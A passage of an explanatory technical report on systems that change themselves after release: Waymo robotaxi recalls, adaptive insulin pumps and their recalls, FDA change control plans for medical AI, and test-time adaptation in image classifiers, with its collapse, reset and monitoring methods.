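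### Violations after the correction

The Austin district reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still running the old software, since the update took until 17 November to reach them all. But the violations continued into the new year, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

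The NTSB described how a violation happened in Austin on 12 January, after the correction. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

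In this incident, the car had reached the right state by itself, and a person told it to leave that state. Remote workers are part of the safety system, and new software in the car does not prevent their mistakes. This also weakens the case for relying on remote confirmation, which had already overloaded the workers in San Francisco three weeks earlier.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been adequate. The investigation covers 2,895 cars, and most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

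Without that total and the dates, outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months. To use invented numbers, if it caused 20 violations in that time and the corrected version allowed 30 over the next ten months, 60 per cent of the violations would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70 per cent. NHTSA's "most" is therefore compatible with a real improvement, but not with the complete removal of the defect that a recall is supposed to achieve.

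### Restricting the fleet until a correction is ready

A company that has found a fault but cannot yet fix it can keep its cars away from the conditions that trigger the fault. Waymo did this in spring 2026, after discovering that its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April, while engineers worked on a lasting remedy. The fleet became fail-degraded, since the cars still carried passengers but in fewer conditions.

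NHTSA reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones. The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused injuries. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to people working on the road, and the company then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

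In late November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes. A second recall covered the cars' failure to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is partly social, with endless situations that no rule covers, and expects the company to solve them "recall by recall". That may work for faults that appear in minor incidents, but it is a poor way to discover one like Cruise's, where the first known case left a woman trapped under the car.

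## Insulin pumps and medical software that change after approval

An automated insulin pump changes one of its own settings every few days while someone is wearing it, whereas Waymo's cars change only when engineers send them new software. The pump falls back to a simpler mode when it loses its sensor signal.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, while too little lets glucose rise and after some hours can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill. A pump supplies a slow background flow, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and to correct high glucose. A conventional pump follows a preset schedule for the basal rate, while an automated pump varies it according to the wearer's glucose.

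### How the Omnipod 5 doses and learns

The Omnipod 5, from the American company Insulet, is a small insulin pump, or Pod, that sticks to the skin. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* explains that a separate sensor on the body sends the Pod a glucose reading every five minutes, and software in the Pod then sets a tiny dose or none. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, the software predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and raises, lowers or pauses the basal flow to bring glucose towards a target, which the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Users still enter their meals, so specialists call the system a "hybrid" closed loop.

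The five-minute response is ordinary feedback and leaves the device unchanged. The system modifies itself when the user changes the Pod, about every three days. It then calculates a new "adaptive basal rate", the starting point for its later adjustments, from the total insulin that recent Pods delivered, giving older Pods less weight. German and Austrian guidelines, *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, state that the last four or five Pods, or 12 to 15 days, have the strongest influence. An international position statement, *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, describes a memory that fades over only six days.

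Suppose, using invented weights, that the new estimate of daily need is 70 per cent of the old estimate plus 30 per cent of the latest Pod's daily dose. A person who normally uses 40 units a day falls ill and needs 60. The estimate rises to 46 after one Pod, 50.2 after two and 56.6 after five. Because the estimate changes slowly, one unusual weekend has little effect on the settings, and the five-minute loop can compensate while the estimate catches up.

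### Limits on the dose and the fallback

The software can deliver at most four times the adaptive basal rate, so it raises its own limit when it raises its estimate of daily insulin need. If half of that need is basal insulin, an estimate of 40 units gives a rate of 0.83 units an hour and a limit of 3.3. An estimate of 56.6 units raises the limit to 4.7, an increase of more than 40 per cent. NASA's rocket controller is stricter, because its limits are multiples of settings that engineers chose and the controller can't change. However, *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* mentions restrictions on how high the Omnipod's adaptation can go.

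If the sensor signal is missing for more than 20 minutes, the system can enter a limited mode, in which it delivers the adaptive rate or the rate the user programmed by hand, whichever is lower. This makes it fail-degraded, since insulin still flows but no longer responds to glucose. Because the system uses the lower rate, an adaptive rate that is too high cannot cause an overdose by itself, provided the programmed rate is right. The system will still deliver an adaptive rate that is too low, but harm from too little insulin usually develops more slowly than harm from too much. The same reasoning favoured a braking monitor that could lengthen its safety distance but not shorten it.

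The programmed rate has no effect while automation is running, so a user can easily forget to update it. For this reason, clinicians keep adjusting it during pregnancy, when insulin needs change a great deal.

### What the trials measured

Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *New closed-loop insulin systems* provides the results below for Medtronic's 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop pump on the market. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* and *Closed-loop therapy* provide those for the Omnipod 5.

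| Pump and design | Participants | Time in range before, or in control group | Time in range with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, before and after, 3 months | 30 adolescents | 60% | 67% |
| 670G, before and after, 3 months | 94 adults | 69% | 74% |
| Omnipod 5, before and after, 3 months | 112 children aged 6 to 13 | 52.5% | 68.0% |
| Omnipod 5, before and after, 3 months | 128 people aged 14 or over | 64.7% | 73.9% |
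| Omnipod 5, randomised with control group | Adults | 44% | 61% |

The randomised trial is the best evidence because people who join a study may look after themselves more carefully whatever pump they wear, and a comparison group accounts for this. Its difference of 17 percentage points equals about four hours a day. The before-and-after gains with the Omnipod 5 lasted through a three-month extension, with time in range at 66 per cent for the children and 73 per cent for the older group. In a later analysis of 12 months of data from nearly 70,000 users, median time in range was 61 per cent for those under 18 and 66 per cent for adults. Adults spent 0.9 per cent of the time below range and the younger group 1.2 per cent.

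All these studies compare automation as a whole with some other treatment, so they don't show how much the learning adds to the five-minute loop. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same pump with its adaptive rate switched on and with it frozen.

### Users who left automatic mode for good

*Current Diabetes Technology* explains that to use automatic mode, 670G users had to prick a finger and calibrate the sensor every 12 hours, and again whenever the pump alerted them. When a pump of this kind leaves automatic mode, it returns to its preset rates. Each exit is reasonably safe, since the user gets the treatment that pumps gave before automation, but someone has to respond to the alert and restore automatic mode, sometimes at night.

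*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system had stopped using the algorithm altogether within three to six months. In some groups, mostly younger people, average use fell to 50 per cent by six months. The reasons included frustration with the technology, an unexpectedly high workload, supply problems, cost and discomfort, so exits from automatic mode explain only part of the drop in use.

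*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on hybrid closed-loop pumps. Six stopped using automatic mode within six months and four more did so later. Average time in automatic mode fell from 78 per cent at four weeks to 63 per cent at six months.

Medtronic's next system did better. In its main trial, reported in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants spent over 94 per cent of the time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week on average. About two-fifths of those exits came when a temporary fallback called Safe Basal timed out because the sensor had expired or lacked a calibration. A quarter of all exits happened overnight. In another trial that compared the two systems directly, participants had fewer alerts and more time in range with the new system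 than with the 670G, and a similar amount of low glucose. The new system also had new dosing features, so the reduction in alerts may not explain all of the improvement.

Pump users can tire of false or trivial alarms, like the fighter pilots who switched off their ground-collision warnings. A user who switches off the automation is on the fallback permanently. A designer who makes the pump leave automatic mode at the slightest doubt may therefore reduce the total time that mode protects people.

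### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Stopping an insulin pump can injure the user directly. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed a fault in Tandem Diabetes Care's Mobi pump in its most serious recall class. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump could detect a blockage where there was none, then suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries associated with the problem, and no deaths.

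The backup in Phan and colleagues' simulated pancreas was to turn off the pump. That is the right response to falling glucose, but if the user is asleep or doesn't notice the alarm, the pump can stay off after the danger has passed. Another Mobi fault involved the small motor that makes the pump vibrate for alerts. According to an FDA notice, the software could wrongly detect that the motor had failed. MedTech Dive reports that this malfunction stopped insulin delivery and that Tandem knew of four serious injuries.

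Some faults occurred when sensor readings stopped or resumed. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns software that misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in readings if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap. The pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn off automatic adjustment immediately and rely on their preset rates, a fallback that protected them from the faulty software. PlainRecalls, which republishes FDA records, reports that Tandem recalled 122,958 units later that year because later versions of the software could give an unexpected automatic correction dose when paired with a particular sensor.

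The Omnipod 5 had the opposite problem from the false blockage alarms, a real fault that sometimes triggered no alarm. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) describes Pods in which a small tear in the internal tubing let insulin leak inside the Pod. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April. A separate FDA *Insulin Pump Recall* notice links 24 more reported injuries to a second defect, a tear in the tube just above the skin. One alert could still warn the user, but according to recall text copied by Beudamed, it responds to persistently high glucose and to the software reaching its dosing limit, not to the leak itself.

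A leak could also make the adaptive rate too high. The rate depends on how much insulin the Pods have delivered, and a Pod that can't detect a leak would presumably count the lost insulin as delivered. With the invented weights used earlier, if a Pod pumped out 60 units a day but only 40 reached the body, the estimated need would rise from 40 to 46, and the next, intact Pod would start with a basal rate 15 per cent too high. The five-minute loop would probably cut the dose as glucose fell, and the FDA's notices mention only under-delivery, so this danger is theoretical. But the device can't directly distinguish a broken tube from a wearer who needs more insulin, and its correction is appropriate only when the wearer needs more.

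### Changes approved in advance

The Omnipod 5 changes one number using a fixed rule, while retraining an AI model can change all its parameters at once. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 5's rule with the rest of the pump in January 2022. In the United States, a maker normally must file a new submission with the FDA before releasing any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original device.

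The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). One of several hypothetical devices in the December 2024 text is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms.

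The plan begins with a description of modifications. For the intensive-care software, the planned modification is retraining to significantly lower the false-alarm rate while keeping sensitivity (the share of real episodes the software catches) within a set margin of the original version's. The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test.

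A modification protocol then sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The developers must not have access to the test data during retraining. If the new version misses its targets and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

The protocol should compare each new version with the original as well as with the latest one. Suppose the original software catches 90 per cent of episodes and a new version may fall short by up to 2 percentage points. If each version were compared only with the one before, five updates could bring sensitivity down to 80 per cent without failing a test. Comparison with the original keeps the minimum at 88 per cent. The test also has to be large enough to show that a new version meets this minimum. If the version catches 450 episodes out of 500, the 95 per cent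 confidence interval runs from about 87 to 93 per cent, which doesn't rule out a true sensitivity below 88. With 900 out of 1,000, the interval starts just above 88.

The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, including how they affect one another. For example, fewer false alarms might help nurses respond faster to real ones, but the assessment would also have to cover patients whose episodes the new version misses.

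If the retrained software passes, the maker can release it without a new submission. The maker also updates the labelling and informs users. In the FDA's example, retraining might also produce a model that can predict instability before it begins. The maker could not claim this ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

Makers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The maker put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

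### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes without a person, which it also calls "continuous learning". A plan has to state which changes will be automatic. The agency says it will consider plans that include automatic updates, but that they bring "an additional degree of complexity". It suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go, and encourages them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

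Boundaries alone would not replace the protocol, because checking sensitivity requires someone to establish which patients really became unstable. Judging the device by its own alarms would count every missed episode as a period when the patient was stable. Under the guidance, the maker should therefore explain how it will determine the right answer for each case and whether any of that process will be automatic.

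A plan may also let versions differ between hospitals or even between patients, if it explains which local conditions justify the difference. In the FDA's example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. In a variation, the maker can't use the planned method of establishing the right answers and substitutes another. The plan then no longer covers the change, even though the plan lists it.

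Local versions can fit their patients better, but each has less evidence behind it. A hospital that sees 100 unstable patients a year would need ten years to collect the 1,000 test episodes used in the earlier calculation, and by then the patients and the equipment would have changed.

### How many devices have such plans

In 2024 the FDA authorised 168 devices that use machine learning, and 28 (16.7 per cent) had change control plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The total number of devices with these plans across all years is harder to establish. No published count seems to separate devices that update themselves from those whose makers update them.

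Probably very few medical AI devices retrain themselves in use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI after its release, counts more than 1,500 authorised devices and describes those on the market as "generally locked after authorization". China's regulator does not allow devices to keep learning in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. So the FDA has opened a route for medical AI that corrects itself, but makers have mostly used it to release corrections they developed themselves.

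### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan approved in advance can cover only the changes its writers thought of. If a hospital buys a new kind of scanner, or a new disease alters how its patients' lungs look, the model may get worse in a way that none of the listed changes would fix. *AEGIS* argues that current rules offer no systematic response when performance drifts. The FDA's database of harmful events doesn't capture a gradual decline, because no one has to report it.

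Supporters of the plans reply that the alternative is worse. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a single approval suits software that stays the same, and *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns of bottlenecks that would keep improvements from patients. The FDA's guidance also addresses part of the criticism about drift. A plan can make data drift a trigger for retraining, and the FDA asks makers how they will monitor performance, respond to unknown risks and, where appropriate, return to an earlier version. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that separate draft guidance from 2025 also discusses monitoring for drift.

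This reply works for drift that the maker expected and can measure, such as a slow change in the age of the patients. For anything else, requiring a new submission is sensible, since nobody has yet worked out how to test the repair. But the review takes time, and the hospital has to decide what to do with the device in the meantime. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem. If the patients or the scanners have changed, the earlier version will probably do no better, and the hospital may have to restrict the software's use or switch it off.

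## Image classifiers that retrain on the data they meet

When a hospital buys a new scanner and its image software becomes less accurate, the software could in principle adjust itself to the new images as they arrive. Researchers call this test-time adaptation. The model updates some of its own parameters while in use, learning only from the incoming, unlabeled images. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish test-time adaptation from saving the data for retraining elsewhere.

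ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classifies 76.1 per cent of the photographs in the ImageNet test. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that the classifier's accuracy falls to 18 per cent on ImageNet-C, which adds fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to the same photographs.

### Learning from confidence

NASA's F-15 network learned from an error it could measure. A classifier with an unlabelled photograph has no such measurement, so it needs a substitute. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible class a probability *p*, and the entropy of its prediction,

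*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. After each batch of images, Tent changes the model slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The justification is that confident predictions on corrupted images are, on the whole, more often right.

Suppose a model classifying an image as "cat" or "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. The logit, the raw score behind this probability, is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. The slope of the entropy with respect to a logit *z* is −*zp*(1 − *p*), which is −0.097 here. One gradient step of size 1 to reduce the entropy raises the logit to 0.503 and the probability to about 0.62. Ten such steps raise the probability to 0.90. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so if the animal is a dog, the model becomes more confident in a mistake.

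In a real network, Tent leaves the logits alone and adjusts the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network:

*x*′ = γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are parameters learned in training. Tent recomputes μ and σ for every batch. If fog lowers a signal's mean from 10 to 4, subtracting the new mean undoes that change. The entropy steps then adjust only γ and β, which make up less than 1 per cent of the model's parameters. Each adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

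In early tests on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted pictures in ten classes, Tent reduced the error rate from 40.8 to 14.3 per cent. On the 100-class version, it reduced the rate from 67.2 to 37.3 per cent. Remeasuring μ and σ alone reduced the two rates to 17.3 and 42.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from remeasuring and not from the entropy steps. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all strengths of corruption, Tent's error rate was 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for remeasuring μ and σ alone.

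Wang and colleagues also reported that Tent raised the error rate of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent when the model was tested on photographed house numbers. When most of a model's answers are wrong, making it more confident probably reinforces mistakes more often than it helps.

Methods that help with artificial corruptions do not reliably help with natural changes. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) includes results for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. The model scored 62.31 per cent without adaptation, 62.29 with Tent and 80.28 with another method, SHOT. But on a set of online comments, SHOT lowered the score from 55.38 to 13.93 per cent. The hospital with the new scanner might find that its classifier improves a lot, stays the same or gets much worse, depending on the method it chooses.

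### How a model collapses

Tent applies the same normalisation parameters to every image. Wang and colleagues relied on this to stop Tent from simply making each prediction certain on its own, but this sharing also lets common answers replace rare ones.

Suppose a batch holds three pictures with "cat" probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45, and the model can only add the same amount to all three logits. Raising the logits lowers the entropy of the first two pictures and increases that of the third, so a step of size 1 to reduce the average entropy moves all three towards "cat" and away from "dog". The third picture's probability goes from 0.45 to 0.46. If the same batch keeps arriving, that probability passes 0.5 on the fourth step, and from then on raising the logits lowers the entropy of all three pictures. A real network can change in far more ways, but over a long run it can drift similarly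 until it gives the same few answers to everything.

Early tests were too short to reveal this. Researchers usually restored the original model before testing each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and strength in ImageNet-C. Each combination has 50,000 images, so with batches of 64, Tent made about 780 updates between resets.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images. Two corruptions affect every image, and one slowly strengthens as the other fades. The researchers chose the corruption strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would classify about 34, 17 or 2 per cent of the images correctly at the three difficulty levels, and made nine runs at each level. They counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model.

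| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ for each batch, no learning | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| ETA with a reset every 1,000 updates (RDumb) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues tested seven earlier learning methods, and six collapsed on at least one level. One of the six, CoTTA, had been designed for long runs and restored a small random share of its original parameters at every update. Only EATA did not collapse. It penalises parameters for moving away from their original values, much as NASA's rocket controller pulls its multiplier back towards 1. But EATA still performed worse than the unadapted model on the medium level when the researchers used a vision transformer, a different kind of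 network.

The method in the second row of the table, which measures μ and σ afresh on each batch, gives a useful gain and never collapsed in these runs, because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. In the first section's terms, it is not self-modification. ETA's entropy steps do carry over, which lets the model improve further but also lets its mistakes build up.

### Resetting on a schedule

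RDumb uses ETA, a method related to Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images. RDumb also restores the original parameters after every 1,000 updates, or about 117 times in a run. It beat all the earlier methods in the table at every level.

This crude method works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. In separate tests, its accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The reset interval therefore matters little unless it is very short. On a tuning set, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with a reset every 1,000 updates and 46.4 per cent with one every 2,000. It was only 42.1 per cent with a reset every 125 updates, because the model spent too much time relearning.

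The reset adds a fail-safe mechanism to a fail-correct system. The model corrects itself between resets, and each reset discards those corrections and restores a version that engineers have tested. Resets run on a fixed schedule and need no monitor, so they happen even if the model is confidently wrong and nothing looks amiss. They also prevent bad updates from accumulating for more than 1,000 batches.

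However, returning to a known version does not guarantee a safe state. The unadapted model gets 17 per cent of the medium images right and 1.5 per cent of the hard ones, so a driverless car that went back to such a model in fog would still need to stop. Adaptation can also do harm between resets. On the hard level, one of the nine network designs that Press and colleagues tried scored 8.0 per cent with RDumb and 9.3 per cent with no adaptation.

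### Keeping the original model as a reference

Many later methods run two copies of the model. The "student" changes with every batch, and the "teacher" supplies the answers it learns from. The teacher is usually a slow average of past students:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student,

where β is now an averaging constant, typically 0.999. The averaging was supposed to prevent collapse. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that it only delays it. After *n* updates, the original model's share of the teacher is β to the power *n*. With β at 0.999, this share is 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, mistakes included, and it passes those mistakes on to the next one.

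Their remedy was to freeze the teacher. In one of their simplified tests, a student with an averaged teacher classified 27.3 per cent of ImageNet-C correctly in a single pass, but only 7.9 per cent over 20 repetitions. With a frozen teacher, it classified 28.8 per cent correctly in a single pass and 31.3 per cent over 20 repetitions. A teacher averaged more slowly, with β at 0.9999, beat the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions of one test but fell well below it by 100 repetitions. The FDA's advice to compare each retrained version with the original, and not only with the latest one, guards against the same kind of drift.

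A frozen reference helps only while the original model's predictions are reliable. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that weakens the original model's influence when its predictions become uncertain. In a stress test, the researchers scrambled the original model's class labels so that it was confident but wrong. With a vision transformer, the error rate on CCC was then about 1.1 percentage points higher than that of the same method without the anchor. The safeguard measures confidence, so it may only partly protect against an original model that is confidently wrong.

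### Resets triggered by a warning

A fixed schedule discards useful learning when nothing is wrong and may come too late when something is. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when its answers become unusually concentrated on a few classes. They average the logits over a batch, turn the averages into probabilities and calculate

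*C* = Σ *p* ln *p*,

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. With four classes, *C* is −1.39 if the batch's answers are evenly spread, −0.94 if one class has 70 per cent and the others 10 each, and 0 if one class has everything. A reset follows when *C* rises above its own running average. The further it rises, the more layers go back to their original values, starting with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin.

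Lim and colleagues added this to ROID, a 2024 method that continually blends the updated parameters with the original ones, and ran the combination on CCC.

| Network and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, ROID with scheduled resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50, ROID with triggered resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |
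| Vision transformer, no adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| Vision transformer, ROID with triggered resets | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

The triggered resets helped most on the hard level, where collapse is most likely. The trigger can also fire on a healthy model when the stream really does contain mostly one class. Still, accuracy went up when the researchers made the trigger more sensitive, so that it reset healthy models more often. A needless reset makes an image classifier slightly worse for a few hundred batches, but a needless stop of an insulin pump can send its wearer to the hospital, so the result doesn't justify sensitive triggers in general.

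The table also shows that a vision transformer that never adapts beats every adapted ResNet-50 on the easy level and comes close to the best of them on the medium level. A developer who can release a better fixed model may gain as much from that as from letting the old one adapt.

### When the input stream misleads the update

Adaptation can also go wrong within a single batch. If every picture shows a giraffe, the batch average includes whatever giraffes have in common, and subtracting it removes the features that identify them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured the effect on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their update measured new means and standard deviations and averaged the predictions for each picture and its mirror image. It worked well when the classes were mixed. When the same pictures arrived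 grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.58 per cent, against 50.88 per cent for the unadapted model. A wildlife camera facing a herd would produce such batches even with no fault in the camera or software.

An attacker may also manipulate the inputs. An adapting classifier uses the whole batch to change itself, so anyone who supplies part of the batch has some influence over everyone's results, which is not true of a fixed classifier. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that when attackers controlled 5 per cent of a batch of ImageNet-C images, targeted attacks on other people's images could succeed more than 92 per cent of the time.

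Scheduled resets would limit how long an attack's effects last, but they would not stop an attack that does its damage within one batch. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that engineers can wrap around existing methods, since malicious inputs may affect both current predictions and later updates. It also describes an earlier defence that replaces the batch mean with the median. If nine signals equal 1 and the tenth equals 100, the mean is 10.9 but the median is still 1. Such defences make an attack harder, but the classifier still depends on strangers' data.

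### Monitoring without the right answers

All these safeguards would be easier to design if the system could detect when an update had made it worse. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine how far the relation between inputs and right answers has changed. The proof compares two situations with identical inputs. The right answer is always "no" in the first and always "yes" in the second. A monitor that receives only the inputs must give the same verdict in both, although a model that always answers "yes" is always wrong in the first and always right in the second. Any monitor that works without labels therefore depends on an assumption about how the right answers relate to the inputs.

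Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate a model's error rate from how often it is uncertain, and they state the assumption behind this openly. Before release, engineers use labelled images to measure what share of the model's answers are uncertain but right. In use, they subtract that share from the share of all answers that are uncertain. If 45 per cent of answers in use are uncertain and 10 per cent were uncertain but right before release (invented figures), at least 35 per cent should now be wrong. If the error rate was 20 per cent at release and the engineers tolerate five points more, the alarm goes off above 25 per cent, so it would go off here. The full method adds a margin for chance, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm during a run. This limit was 20 per cent in the tests.

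The subtraction is valid only if uncertain but correct answers do not become more common, or if enough confident mistakes offset them. Tent raises confidence by design, so a fixed cut-off for "uncertain" would soon miss errors. Schirmer and colleagues recalculate the cut-off for each updated model, using 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions. Under heavy noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches for every adaptation method they tried. It stayed silent on ordinary images and detected a collapse they had caused with an excessive learning rate. For methods that adapt only the network's last layer, uncertainty was a poor guide, so they had to use a different signal. Checking the assumption behind the subtraction requires labels from the new conditions.

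The alarm can also be late, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge. This is partly because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model makes 20 per cent errors for 10,000 batches and then suddenly makes 80 per cent. Even with perfect measurement, the average does not pass 25 per cent until about 910 batches later, or some 58,000 images at 64 to a batch. Restarting the average from time to time would shorten the delay, but each new period would add another chance of a false alarm.

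An alarm can be unreliable even when the true labels are available. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic 96 steps ahead. The true values arrive eventually, so the forecast errors can be used both to adapt the model and to trigger the alarm. The alarm is guaranteed to have at most a 5 per cent chance of going off falsely in a run, assuming the errors are equally likely to come in any order. But consecutive forecasts overlap in 95 of their 96 steps, so one surprising value affects many errors in a row. In simulations where nothing was wrong, the alarm went off in two or three of 60 runs with independent errors and in 58 or 59 with overlapping ones. Some of the protective responses to an alarm then made the forecasts worse.

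Adaptation could also hide a real change. When a series shifted permanently, the adapting model adjusted within one forecast length and its errors returned to normal, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. Engineers who want to detect such changes should therefore monitor a frozen copy. They should often use its forecasts too, because the adapting model did worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons under realistic conditions.

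### Accepting or rejecting each update

A system can keep its old parameters unless there is good evidence for the new ones, instead of waiting for an alarm. Ariq and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the updated model's error minus the old model's, and accept the update only if this limit is below zero. They tested the rule on Covertype, a forest dataset. Without the rule, adapting raised the error by up to 2.75 percentage points. The rule rejected every update, which prevented this harm but also gave up some gains of less than a percentage point that 10,000 labelled examples could have confirmed.

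The rule does not yet work for deep image classifiers. One term in the limit alone allowed for 45.9 percentage points of extra error, so the rule rejected every update, which left the system equivalent to a fixed model that takes more computation to run. Ariq and colleagues describe useful certificates for such networks as an open problem.

A few labels from the new conditions work better. Zhang and colleagues built a controller that compares the unadapted model with several adapted versions on the same labelled images. It focuses on images on which the versions disagree, because the others can't show which version is better, and stops requesting labels when more would not change the choice. On the images grouped by class, where the fixed update had fallen to 22.58 per cent, the controller reached 51.28 per cent, slightly better than no adaptation.

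Its gains elsewhere were modest. On 750,000 ImageNet-C images, a simpler version of the rule reduced the error from 50.14 to 49.55 per cent, and nearly a quarter of the updates it accepted did not help. On VLCS, another image collection, always adapting lowered accuracy by 11.26 points and adapting selectively lowered it by 0.35, so leaving the model unchanged would have been best. The ImageNet-C test also needed about four labels for every batch, besides those used in trial updates, which a radiologist could supply in a hospital but nobody could supply to a car in traffic.

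### Where the methods stand

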